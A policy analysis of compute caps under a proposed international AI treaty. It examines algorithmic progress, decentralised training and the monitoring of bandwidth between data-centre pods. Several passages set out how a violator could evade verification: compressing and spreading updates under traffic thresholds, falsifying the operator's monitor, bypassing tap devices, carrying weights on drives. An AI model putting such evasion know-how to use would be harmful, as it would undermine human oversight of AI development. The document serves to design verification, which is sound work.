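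None of the measured rates is reliable. Companies often keep their training computation secret, so some of the trends are based on only a few models. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5 and Grok 4, which have similar scores. GPT-5 came out about a month later and used about a fifth of the computation. If that rate held for a year, the computation needed to reach a given score would fall by a factor of more than 200 million. Readers of MIRI's post also pointed out that developers may tune new models to do well on popular tests, which would make progress look faster than it is.

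*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a better reason to expect slower progress under a treaty. It suggests that two changes account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023. Developers replaced an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer that nearly all language models now use, and they found a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both changes help more in larger training runs. Epoch AI reports that in the paper's experiments the transformer reduced the computation needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16. If much of the measured progress depends on ever larger runs, a treaty that stopped runs from growing would slow it. But the experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from there to 10^23.

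Epoch AI thinks better training data may account for even more of the progress, and a cap would do less to stop that. In a method called distillation, developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of the training computation. If a treaty left large models in service, small sites would still have many large models to distill. But distillation mostly spreads existing abilities, so it is more useful for catching up with the frontier than for passing it.

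Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of progress at the usual rate. Another invention on that scale could make a cap obsolete before anyone noticed.

Rahman's rate of 1.5 is plausible after a treaty takes effect if governments can enforce a ban on research into better algorithms. Until the treaty takes effect, the higher rates apply. MIRI imagined that its agreement would take effect one or two years after publication. If algorithms improved threefold a year, after two years a run of 10^24 FLOP would be as effective as a run of 9 × 10^24 at the start. If they improved tenfold a year, it would match a run of 10^26, about a fifth of the compute used in the largest runs when the draft came out. Negotiators should therefore recalculate the cap just before they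 sign, instead of copying a number from a draft.

Meanwhile, serving needs have been rising. Models have become larger, and a rack now holds about 290 H100-equivalents, compared with 164 a generation ago. A rule that allowed "one rack" would let a site of Rubin chips reach 10^24 FLOP in 18 days and 10^25 in six months, at 8 bits and 50% utilisation. Serving needs should stop rising once the treaty bans larger models, but they may not fall quickly. If the cap began at 164 H100-equivalents and fell threefold each year, after about 17 months it would be too low for a site to run Kimi K3. At Rahman's slower rate, this would take nearly four years.

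### Ways to revise the cap

The simplest choice is a fixed number. Operators would know what they could build, and governments would not have to reopen the argument every year. Scher and colleagues point to the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. But a kiloton is always the same amount of energy, whereas a given amount of computation produces a more capable model as methods improve. A fixed cap would therefore depend heavily on the ban on research.

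Alternatively, the treaty could schedule cuts in advance. If the cap fell by a third each year, in line with Rahman's assumption, it would go from 16 H100-equivalents to about 11, then 7, then 5. In practice it would have to fall in larger steps, because many operators own servers with eight chips. Scher and colleagues mention 8 H100-equivalents as a possible lower limit. Scheduled cuts are predictable, but the drafters would have to guess the rate of progress years ahead. Too high a guess would close useful serving sites unnecessarily, and too low a guess would make the cap ineffective even if everyone obeyed it.

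A technical body could respond to evidence instead. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recommends that any such threshold come with a way to update it. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the treaty's technical body could immediately change the size at which a cluster is covered if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would last thirty days unless the Executive Council approved an extension. The Council would initially consist of the United States and China, and either could block an extension.

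The technical body would also get some evidence from reported training runs. If the resulting models became more capable than expected, the body would learn that methods or data had improved despite the restrictions. It would not see secret research or runs too small to require a report.

The veto is the main weakness. A government with many small clusters could block a lower limit, and the old limit would return after thirty days. An emergency cut could also expire before owners had finished moving their chips into declared facilities, since the draft gives them 120 days to do this when the treaty begins. They could switch the chips off in the meantime.

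The best option is probably a combination, in which the cap falls on a schedule unless the Executive Council agrees to delay a cut. A veto of the delay would leave the cut in place. The technical body should still be able to order a faster reduction in an emergency, because a schedule set in advance can't account for a sudden improvement in algorithms.

All of these methods are eventually limited by how small a cluster governments can find. Scher and colleagues think that governments could easily find sites with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000, are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. If the cap fell to one or two chips, inspectors would have to look for workstations. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that controls on computing would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Revising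 the cap can postpone that point, but only restrictions on research could prevent it, and those would be much harder to verify than a count of chips.

### Post-training on a small site

A developer can use post-training, which includes fine-tuning on new examples and reinforcement learning, to improve an existing model with much less computation than it took to create. Epoch AI cites estimates that individual post-training methods have usually improved models as much as 5 to 30 times the training computation would have. It also cites estimates that early reasoning models gained about as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the computation.

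For this reason, the draft sets a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for post-training. At 8 bits and 50% utilisation, sixteen H100s would pass it in 73 days and a GB200 rack in about a week. To stop a single site from passing it within two years, the cap on cluster size would have to be 1.6 H100-equivalents, which is too small to serve a large model.

A low cap would prevent a small site from fully retraining the largest open models by itself, because the site would have too little memory. Adjusting all 671 billion weights of DeepSeek-V3, for example, would take roughly 9,400 to 11,400 GB, far more than sixteen H100s have but less than a GB200 rack has. Methods that adjust only a small fraction of a model's weights, however, need much less memory.

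The cap would not prevent developers from splitting reinforcement learning across sites, with many small sites generating attempts at tasks and one site using the results to update the model. Limits on the links between sites might help, because the generating sites periodically need a fresh copy of the weights, and inspectors could look for these transfers.

The draft treats reinforcement learning as training, but its definitions do not specify whether the computation used to generate attempts counts towards the ceiling. Drafters should specify that it does. Otherwise, a developer could report only the computation used for updates and leave out most of the computation.

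### AI research by served models

A cap limits the size of each site but not the number of sites. A country that split a million H100s into 62,500 sites of sixteen would have enough memory to run about 3.8 million long DeepSeek-V3 agent sessions at once. Those agents could do AI research if the models were good enough. Companies could also get better answers from existing models by running them longer on each problem, and their capacity to do so also depends on the total number of chips across all sites.

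Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable of substantially speeding up the creation of superintelligence. That judgement is now more than a year old, and the parties to a treaty would have to reconsider it for the models in service when the treaty took effect. MIRI notes that OpenAI plans to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If companies had such a model before the treaty took effect, they could keep running it at small sites without breaking a cap on cluster size.

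The cap would still restrict what these agents could test. On sixteen H100s, they could complete a run of 10^22 FLOP about once a week, but not a frontier-scale experiment. This matters if the most valuable ideas can be confirmed only in large runs. Epoch AI cites an OpenAI researcher who said that many ideas that look good at small scale fail at large scale. The Epoch AI author leans towards thinking that a shortage of computing power would prevent automated research from accelerating out of control, but considers the evidence weak. Agents might also make progress by improving training data, which may not require such large experiments.

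Inspectors would struggle to detect this research, because it is harder to judge what a site's users are asking for than to check whether the site is changing a model's weights. Some AI companies already monitor requests for signs that users are trying to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how thorough this monitoring is. They accept that if models could do much of the work of AI development, a treaty would need to control serving as well as training, which would be more intrusive.

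A limit on the total number of chips would be easier to verify than a limit on what people may ask. The draft already lets the Executive Council restrict annual production of AI chips to prevent countries from stockpiling them. The council could use the same power to limit the size of the serving fleet. It would have to decide how much useful work to give up, because the limit would reduce medical research and customer service along with AI research.

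## How separate sites could be linked for training

An operator with many permitted sites could combine them for one training run in two ways. It could lay fibre between them and install fast switches to join them into a single network fabric, or it could keep ordinary long-distance connections and use a training method that rarely sends data between sites. Laying fibre wastes hardly any computation, but other governments may notice the construction. Low-communication training needs no construction but wastes more computation as the number of sites grows, so the operator needs more chips.

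### Companies that already train across sites

Large companies have begun to link distant data centres for ordinary commercial reasons. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a site in Atlanta that began operating in October 2025 and connects directly to a sister site in Wisconsin. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts the distance between them at roughly 700 miles (1,100 km). Microsoft added more than 120,000 miles of fibre across the United States in a year for this network. TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils its first "AI superfactory"* reports that part of the network is older fibre that the company repurposed. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel puts Microsoft's deals with fibre companies at more than $10 billion. These reports are good evidence that the network exists, but weaker evidence of how well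 a single training job runs across it.

Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model in several data centres, though Transformer says it is unclear how many there were or how far apart. Epoch AI writes that Google split the Gemini 2.5 run between nearby buildings, and its *Power demands of frontier AI training* says the company has also trained models across several campuses. SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training* describes three Google sites about 15 miles apart around Council Bluffs and Omaha, and another about 50 miles away, in a region where the company was installing fast fibre. The longest distance in a published test is probably the 1,000 km between two data centres where NVIDIA tried training a model with 340 billion parameters in May 2025.

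These companies linked a few very large sites. A cluster cap would leave an operator with hundreds of small ones, which it could link by the same method but with different costs.

### What the fibre costs

Epoch AI's study of a hypothetical training run across 23 linked sites shows that distance by itself barely slows training. The run would use 10 gigawatts to train a model with 72 trillion parameters, about a hundred times as many as DeepSeek-V3. Each step would take about five seconds. Epoch AI allows another quarter of a second for the sites to exchange gradients, so a 100-day run would last at most five days longer. Light takes only 24 milliseconds to travel through the 4,800 km of fibre. Sending the gradients takes most of the rest of that quarter-second, even at 6 Pb/s between neighbouring sites, which is 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable.

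Installing the fibre would cost about $290 million, and the switches would cost about $120 million. Together they would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres. Nobody has attempted a training run of this size, and the study assumes that engineers have solved the problems of coordinating the chips inside each site.

Trenching makes up a larger share of the cost when sites are small, because a kilometre of trench costs the same whether it leads to a giant data centre or a single pod. Epoch AI puts the cost of underground installation at about $53,000 per kilometre. The table applies that price to Scher and Thiergart's example of 128 pods linked in a chain, each with 128 H100s. At $4 million each, the pods would cost $512 million.

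| Distance between neighbouring pods | Cost of laying the cable | Share of the cost of the pods |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | $0.7 million | 0.1% |
| 1 km | $6.7 million | 1.3% |
| 10 km | $67 million | 13% |
| 100 km | $673 million | 131% |

A minimum distance of 100 km would more than double the cost of the project, and even 10 km would add noticeably to it. But these costs apply only if the operator has to dig to lay cable. On Epoch AI's figures, one pair of fibres can carry about 51 Tb/s. Training Llama 3.1 405B on these pods would need only about 1 Tb/s in each direction between them, so one spare pair in an existing cable would be more than enough. An operator who could rent that pair would pay for the equipment at each end but avoid nearly all the costs in the table.

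### What distance buys

Distance between sites helps a treaty mainly by giving other governments warning. To join sites in different towns with new fibre, an operator has to get permits, order long-distance optical equipment and send crews to dig along the roads. Contractors, local officials and suppliers would know about some of this work. Epoch AI expects the permits for lines between American states to be complicated even for a legal project. A government breaking the treaty would still have to dig, though it could approve its own permits and so lose less time than a company.

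Equipment orders are a weaker sign than trenches that sites are being linked. Epoch AI's design uses a common type of switch that costs about $20,000, and data centres buy many of these for ordinary work. Inspectors would learn more from an order if the treaty already limited what each site may install.

It is hard to estimate how much warning the construction would give, because it is unclear how Microsoft counted the 120,000 miles of fibre it added in a year. Network companies often count every strand in a cable separately. Counted that way, Epoch AI's network would need about 716,000 miles of fibre, six times what Microsoft added. If Microsoft instead counted the length of the routes, its crews could have built Epoch AI's network in under two weeks. A drafter should not base a warning time on either figure.

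An operator could link clusters in separate rooms with almost no warning, because nobody outside the building would see a technician run a cable between them. Putting the clusters in adjoining buildings would help little, because the operator usually controls the ground between the buildings and may already have ducts there. Meta and Google use neighbouring buildings as parts of one training system. Even a distance of 15 miles may not ensure enough warning in a region where one company has installed its own fibre.

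A minimum distance between sites works only if the rule also accounts for existing fibre. Two sites 5 km apart with no cable between them may be harder to join than two sites 500 km apart on the same company's network.

### Training that communicates rarely

Ordinary training is far too slow over the internet because the computers have to exchange gradients after every step. Epoch AI calculates that computers on typical home connections would need 5,000 years to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 this way.

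Low-communication training avoids most of these exchanges. Each site starts with the same weights and trains its own copy on its own share of the text for a fixed number of steps (about 24 to 500 in published experiments). It then subtracts its new weights from the old ones to get one large correction covering all of those steps. The sites average their corrections, use the average to update the shared weights, and start again. If they exchange results every 100 steps instead of every step, they send a hundredth as much data. They can reduce this further by rounding the numbers or sending only the largest ones. DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, works this way, and most later methods build on it.

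*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published run of this kind, in which volunteers trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. Anyone with suitable hardware could join. At least 70 participants took part at some point, and about 17 contributed to a typical round. They exchanged results only every 30 steps and compressed them more than 146-fold, which reduced the traffic to less than a four-thousandth of what ordinary training would need. Each round took 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication.

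Lidin and colleagues compared the result with two earlier internet runs and with models trained in ordinary clusters. Each score in the table is the average of their results on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning. The computation figures use the usual estimate of six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

| Model | Trained over | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Average score |
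|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 57.7% |
| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 49.0% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 69.6% |
| LLM360 K2 | One cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 69.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | One cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 71.3% |

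Covenant-72B is about as good as K2, which took slightly more computation. The comparison is loose because the developers used different text and training recipes, and better text could hide any loss in quality from training over the internet. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so a model that roughly matches it is far behind the models that companies now serve. Consilience did much worse than the smaller INTELLECT-1, which suggests that successful training over the internet still depends heavily on the method and the data.

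For a treaty, the amount of computation used to train Covenant-72B matters more than the model's score. Training took just under half of the 10^24 FLOP that the draft by Scher and colleagues would allow, and about a thousandth of the computation in the largest runs when that draft came out. The run shows that about twenty small sites can train a large model together. But each participant needed at least eight B200 chips, slightly more than the draft would allow without registration.

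*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model across its own data centres in four American regions, more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have on the same links. The links carried 2 to 5 Gb/s, well under the 25 Gb/s threshold in the draft's bandwidth clause. In the team's tests, models trained this way scored 64.1% on average, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training.

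In earlier versions, every group of chips had to wait for the slowest one before continuing. The accompanying paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), describes a version in which a central program collects updates from whichever groups are ready, gives more weight to groups that have processed more text, and leaves out any that have failed. With eight groups, this matched ordinary training for models of up to 9 billion parameters. The results for as many as 2.4 million chips come from runs that used only thousands of real chips and simulated the failures that the larger number would suffer. They are evidence about reliability and do not show that the method can train a frontier model.

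Reliability matters to inspectors too, because a training run built this way could continue after they closed one of its sites. It also gives companies a commercial reason to develop these methods. A treaty that restricted this research would restrict methods that engineers want for handling broken chips and combining old hardware with new.

Other developers divide the model itself between computers, so that no participant has to hold all of it. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens in 40 days, with 330 contributors who mostly used consumer graphics cards. Each computer handled a few layers and passed on intermediate results, which the system compressed about a hundredfold. For the same computing power, the system processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s. The run took only about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, but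 it matters for the memory test, which rests on the assumption that splitting a model between sites is a poor option. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz claims about 65% of data-centre speed for an early run with a 100-billion-parameter model. This figure comes from a company, and training speed does not guarantee a good model.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 machines helped improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The machines generating attempts did about four times as much computation as those updating the weights. They could generate attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model, so delays in sending new weights mattered little.

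### How far it could scale

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet used about a thousandth of the computation of frontier runs. Their computation had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. Epoch AI concluded that much larger internet runs are technically feasible, but that independent developers are unlikely to gather enough chips to reach the frontier this decade.

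To estimate how many chips decentralised training networks might gather, Epoch AI looked at other projects that pool computers. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins for medical research, was fast enough at its peak to do 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. The equipment in the Bitcoin network is worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for an AI data centre that could do 3 × 10^27. Epoch AI estimates that today's decentralised networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger. But both projects recruited openly and faced no legal penalty, so they are a poor guide to what a secret network could gather under a treaty.

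Epoch AI's starting point may also be too high. It puts the network behind Covenant-72B at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 300 times less than the largest data centres. Lidin and colleagues report batch sizes and round times that imply the run took about 80 days at roughly 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Unless the network was also doing other work, the largest data centres were more than 4,000 times faster.

The relevant comparison for training across linked sites is the treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, not the frontier, because the treaty stops the frontier from moving. Covenant-72B used about half the compute the ceiling allows. At 20-fold growth a year, a run would reach the ceiling about three months later.

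Adding sites brings diminishing returns because the copies of the model drift apart as they train, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting the computation by a third. If that trend continued, a run with 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as a single cluster. Rahman's worst case is similar, with drift wasting up to 85% of the computation. Both estimates rely on the same experiments, so their agreement is weak support. The eight groups in Google DeepMind's tests showed no clear loss, but test scores may be too coarse to reveal one.

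In May 2026, Rahman, who works for MIRI, used a computer model to work out whether sites below the proposed registration threshold could together exceed the limits in the draft and in existing laws. He found that many such sites, linked by ordinary internet connections, could exceed all of them, which is awkward for MIRI's own proposal. However, he estimates that the hardware would cost $1.6 million for 10^24 FLOP, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26, so the first tenfold increase in computation multiplies the cost by about 19 and the second by more than 120.

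Training across small sites also produces a worse model, because the sites lack the memory to train a large one. Rahman expects a run of 10^26 FLOP across such sites to be only as good as an efficient run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in one cluster. A developer could still prefer a small model because it is cheaper to serve.

The main uncertainty is that these estimates go far beyond any published experiment. A run of 10^24 FLOP would use twice as much compute as Covenant-72B, a run of 10^25 about 20 times as much, and a run of 10^26 about 200 times as much. Rahman extrapolates up to 300-fold in model size and up to 250-fold in the number of copies. Under less favourable assumptions about splitting a model between sites, the largest runs would lose about half of their useful computation. He also assumes that the violator has tens of trillions of tokens of good text, more than anyone has collected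 from the open web.

The estimates could also be wrong in the other direction. Rahman first assumed that sites could compress their updates 16-fold, but Covenant-72B was later trained with 146-fold compression and little apparent loss. His conclusion is fairly secure for the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, but his cost estimate for 10^26 FLOP is closer to a rough guess.

### Why the cap needs other limits

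A cap on the size of each site would make a forbidden run more expensive but not impossible, and the extra cost may be small for a company that already owns a large serving fleet. If DeepSeek had spread the 2,224 chips it used at its peak across separate sites and linked them with fast fibre, the chips could have done 10^25 operations in just over four months at 40% utilisation. With low-communication training that lost five-sixths of the work, they would have come close to the equivalent of 10^25 operations in two years.

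The treaty could not prevent this by limiting the number of chips a company owns. To keep the company from reaching 10^25 FLOP within two years, it would have to limit the company to about 400 H100-equivalents, too few to serve DeepSeek's users. It therefore also has to limit the links between sites that inspectors know about.

Inspectors cannot enforce limits on links at a site they do not know about, so each party would also have to account for all of its chips, wherever they are. The inefficiency of low-communication training makes violations easier to detect, because a violator needs more chips than it would in one cluster and is more likely to leave a gap in the accounts. The size of that gap depends on the ceiling. On Rahman's figures, inspectors would have to notice billions of dollars' worth of missing chips under a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, but only $1.6 million worth under a ceiling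 of 10^24 FLOP.

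## Limiting the connections between declared sites

A size cap also needs a limit on how much data may pass between a pod and anything outside it. The same limit can apply to pods a few metres apart in one hall and to sites in different towns. How well it works depends on how much training traffic differs from serving traffic, and on how far a determined developer can reduce that difference.

### Training and serving traffic

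Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate the gap for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the gradients take up 1.342 TB, and each copy of the model must send and receive that much data at every step. If a step takes ten seconds, each copy needs 134 GB/s in each direction.

For serving, Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume a pod of 72 chips, each handling 10,000 tokens a second, which is roughly the most that SemiAnalysis has measured for this model. At two bytes per token, the pod's text traffic is about 1.4 MB/s. They round the figures and conclude that training needs about 100,000 times as much bandwidth as serving.

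Scher and Thiergart found a ratio of 1.5 million for Llama 3.1 405B. The two estimates for training are almost the same, so the difference comes from serving. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, and in the test they relied on, each chip read only about 310 tokens a second. DeepSeek's model uses 37 billion parameters per token, so a chip processes far more text. As a result, Scher and Thiergart's example limit of 1 Mb/s (0.125 MB/s) is about an eleventh of what a rack serving DeepSeek-R1 at full speed would need.

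A single limit for all pods would therefore be too generous for some and too strict for others. Drafters could set the limit per H100-equivalent, since a more powerful pod serves more text and trains faster. A GB200 rack serving DeepSeek-R1 needs about 9 kB/s per H100-equivalent, while the Llama pod needs less than 1 kB/s.

Chatbots usually show an answer as the model writes it. If every token travels in its own internet packet, each two bytes of text need at least 40 bytes of addressing. An operator under a tight limit would have to bundle many users' tokens together and separate them outside the pod.

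### The experiment

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two rented servers, each with two A100 chips. A 100 Gb/s Ethernet cable joined the servers. Aaron Scher, who co-wrote both the pod proposal and the draft agreement, supervised the project, so the test is not an independent check on either.

They first ran two training jobs that a treaty might forbid. One fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for 400 steps, and the other fine-tuned a small mixture-of-experts model. Both jobs sent an average of 2 to 3 GB/s between the servers. The software had split each model across the servers, so the servers had to exchange parts of the weights as well as gradients. Some other training methods would have sent less data.

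For text serving, they ran Llama 2 70B on one server with answers of up to 1,024 tokens, and traffic averaged about 10 kB/s. Image generation came much closer to the limit they later proposed, peaking at about 700 kB/s when users requested one 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image every two seconds. Five-second video clips caused less traffic than images because they took so long to generate.

They also tried to evade detection with low-communication training, in which the servers exchanged updates only every 500 steps. This cut total traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the exchanges still showed up as bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s, thousands of times the traffic from text serving.

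Based on these results, they propose a limit of 1 MB/s between servers. Their prototype raises an alarm if traffic exceeds that rate for long, or if more than 2 GB passes in an hour. They also suggest that operators and inspectors start from a default of 1 to 10 Mb/s and negotiate a higher limit if an operator can show that its services need one.

The evasion in the test was easy to catch because the servers did not compress their updates or spread them out. If they had sent the same 100 GB at a steady rate, they could have stayed below 1 MB/s by taking about 28 hours, or below the hourly total by taking 50 hours.

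The thresholds also suit the test bench better than a real serving site. At full speed, the 72-chip pod in the paper's own calculation would send about 5 GB an hour, which exceeds 1 MB/s. If a pod that size generated images at the same rate per chip as the test server, it would send around 25 MB/s. Operators could compress the images to reduce this, but such a pod would probably still need its own limit.

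Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge the other weaknesses. They used only four chips, with much slower links inside each server than a production system has. They did not test a real commercial service, scientific computing such as weather simulation, or the small experiments that take up much of an AI company's computing time. They also left out reinforcement learning and methods that train only a small part of a model.

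The experiment's monitoring program ran on the operator's own machines, and an average developer could make it report false figures without much effort. It checked traffic only every 15 seconds, so it could miss a brief burst, although the burst would still count towards the hourly total. It also watched only the connections the experiment used, whereas a full monitor would have to cover every network card, including those technicians use to manage the servers.

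Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a somewhat larger trial, planned for two servers with eight H100s each. An independent team would try to defeat the checks and would publish the results even if they were unfavourable. The company sells verification technology. The trial would not be specifically about bandwidth limits, but it could test claims such as "this cluster ran only inference", which a bandwidth limit is meant to support.

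### Twenty-five gigabits and one megabyte

The draft agreement defines a cluster using a threshold of 25 Gbit/s, or 3.125 GB/s. This is more than 3,000 times the limit of 1 MB/s because its purpose is to determine which chips count as a single cluster. It would not stop separate clusters from training together.

At 25 Gbit/s, a full set of updates for a 671-billion-parameter model takes about seven minutes to send. Ordinary training would be about 43 times slower at that speed, because the pods would have to exchange gradients after every ten-second step. But pods that exchanged updates every 500 steps would have 83 minutes between exchanges, and could send one set while working on the next. At 1 MB/s, each set would take more than 15 days to send.

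Compression reduces the amount of data that sites must exchange. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 method called CocktailSGD, which sends only some of the gradients and uses fewer bits for each number. It shrank the data 117-fold without harming the results when developers fine-tuned an existing model. At hundredfold compression, each update for the 671-billion-parameter model would be 13.4 GB and take less than four hours to send at 1 MB/s.

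The table shows how much slower training would be under each limit than with unlimited bandwidth. It assumes ten-second steps and pods that keep training while they send data. The fourth row uses the exchange frequency and compression reported for Covenant-72B.

| How the pods exchange updates | At 25 Gbit/s | At 1 MB/s | At 1 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, uncompressed | 43 times slower | 134,000 times | 1.1 million times |
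| Every 100 steps, uncompressed | No slower | 1,300 times | 11,000 times |
| Every 500 steps, uncompressed | No slower | 270 times | 2,100 times |
| Every 30 steps, compressed 146-fold | No slower | 31 times | 245 times |
| Every 100 steps, compressed 100-fold | No slower | 13 times | 107 times |
| Every 500 steps, compressed 100-fold | No slower | 2.7 times | 21 times |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect a reasonable limit to slow training by a factor of about 100, which they think would deter a violator. A limit of 1 MB/s would easily slow it that much if the developer sends uncompressed updates. But if the developer compresses them a hundredfold and exchanges them every 100 steps, a 100-day run would take 3.7 years. If it exchanges them every 500 steps, the run would take only about nine months.

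Nobody has shown that the last row is possible for a model this large. The 500-step result comes from a model with 150 million parameters. In a later experiment with 1.1 billion parameters, training was slightly worse than normal with 125 steps between exchanges, and worse still with 500. Scher and Thiergart also warn that multiplying the savings from compression by those from rarer exchanges is imprecise. Compression may work less well on the data coming back to a pod, because each pod sends a different selection of gradients and the average includes all of them.

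A drafter should still treat the 13-fold slowdown as plausible, though it would shrink to about ninefold if the limit rose to the 1.4 MB/s that a full rack may need. The best way to recover some of that slowdown is to set separate limits for incoming and outgoing data, as Scher and Thiergart recommend, because a pod reads much more text than it writes. At the speed DeepSeek reported for its older chips, 72 of them would write only about 0.27 MB/s. Limiting outgoing traffic to that rate would make the same training run about 50 times slower. Newer chips write faster, so operators would want a higher limit.

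Operators could also compress the text itself. Scher and Thiergart think the compressed text might take less than one bit per token. An AI agent's requests mostly repeat earlier parts of the session, so the operator could keep those parts inside the pod and send only the new text.

### Loading the weights

A limit of 1 MB/s would make starting a service slow. At one byte per parameter, the 671-billion-parameter model takes up 671 GB and would take nearly eight days to transfer. Kimi K3 would take about 16 days. If the pod keeps a copy on its own disks, the operator won't have to transfer the model again after every restart, but setting up a new pod or changing the model would still involve a long wait.

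Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending the weights through a server that inspectors trust. The server would check that the treaty permits the model, then pass it to the pod at high speed. This fits a treaty that freezes the set of models, because the server could compare each file with a list of approved ones. The check would also make it harder to distribute a model that someone is secretly training. But the operator would have to let its most valuable files pass through a machine that a rival government has helped to secure. Legally adjusted versions would also need approval before going into service.

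The fast connection should carry data only into the pod. Loading a model requires no large transfer out of the pod, whereas a pod that takes part in training has to send out its updates. Equipment that can physically transmit in only one direction could enforce this, but inspectors would still have to check the incoming files, since they might contain updates from other pods.

Another remedy is to limit the total data transferred over a longer period instead of the speed at each moment. This suits serving, whose traffic is uneven, but an hourly allowance of 2 GB is far too small for loading a large model. A monthly allowance of 671 GB would be enough to load such a model once, but also enough to send 50 compressed training updates of 13.4 GB each, unless the treaty limited the allowance to data entering the pod.

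Treaties could also make exceptions for occasional bursts, as in Scher and Thiergart's proposal to open a fast connection every 48 hours. At 400 Gb/s, the pod could load the model in 13 seconds, but it could also send a complete uncompressed training update in 27 seconds. Exceptions every 48 hours could be frequent enough for some kinds of training. Two days is far longer than the gap between exchanges in runs like Covenant-72B, but developers have also trained specialist models separately for about 10,000 H100-hours each before merging them, which would take a pod of 128 H100s more than three days. Operators might ask for more exceptions if they often changed models or lost equipment to breakdowns.

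Inspectors might want to erase a pod's memory after such a burst to make sure that it holds no hidden model. In *Memory Wipes*, samdorey estimates that wiping a GB200 system takes about 24 hours, mostly because of its disks. Without the disks, one tray of chips would take about 43 minutes. An operator could avoid most of this delay by keeping no large disks in the pod, but would then have to reload the model from outside whenever the pod restarted.

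Someone could bypass the network by carrying the weights in on a portable drive, so the treaty would have to control drives as well. Carrying one uncompressed update out of a pod every day would move as much data as a connection running at 15.5 MB/s.

### Enforcing the limit

**Software counters** are the quickest to introduce. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that one engineer could install them at a company in roughly two weeks, without new equipment. Counters also protect privacy, because they record how much data passes but not its contents. But the operator controls the machines they run on, so rival governments could not rely on counters alone. They are suitable for a company making a voluntary statement about its own activities, or as a second source of evidence.

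**Separate network devices** would enforce the limit outside the operator's servers. In 2026 the engineering company Amodo built a prototype with data processing units, which are network cards with their own processors. Sarbakysh and Moskvin write that the prototype limits the bandwidth of each tray of chips. In a rack, this could restrict the tray's connection to the wider network without restricting the fast links between chips. All the tray's other network cards would have to go through the same device, because otherwise an operator could use them to bypass the limit.

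A related device, the network tap, copies traffic so that inspectors can check it later. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on the lines leaving a data centre would add less than 0.01% to its cost. Taps on the much faster links inside it would add about 0.2% to 1.5%, and might have to record only a sample of the traffic. Enforcing a limit of 1 MB/s is easier than tapping a fast link, although a hall with many pods would need many of the devices that do it.

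A device at the edge of a data centre monitors everything that goes in or out, but not traffic between two pods in the same hall, so each pod in a hall needs its own device. Small separate sites have a practical advantage because each could manage with one device where the line enters the building, as long as nobody had installed another line.

Inspectors can use a simple splitter to copy the light from an optical fibre without slowing the traffic. The short copper cables inside racks are much harder to tap, and Cankaya expects suitable equipment to take at least a year to reach manufacturing. A treaty that lets chips within a rack communicate freely avoids most of this difficulty.

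Neither side would want to trust a device the other had built. An inspector's device might secretly send the operator's data abroad, and an operator's device might report less traffic than it let through. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes that the operator receive a copy of everything the inspectors' equipment sends out. Several simple processors from different suppliers would check one another's results. The design also relies on guarded premises, because an operator could run a cable around even a perfect device, and Cankaya does not count on tamper-evident seals alone to prevent this.

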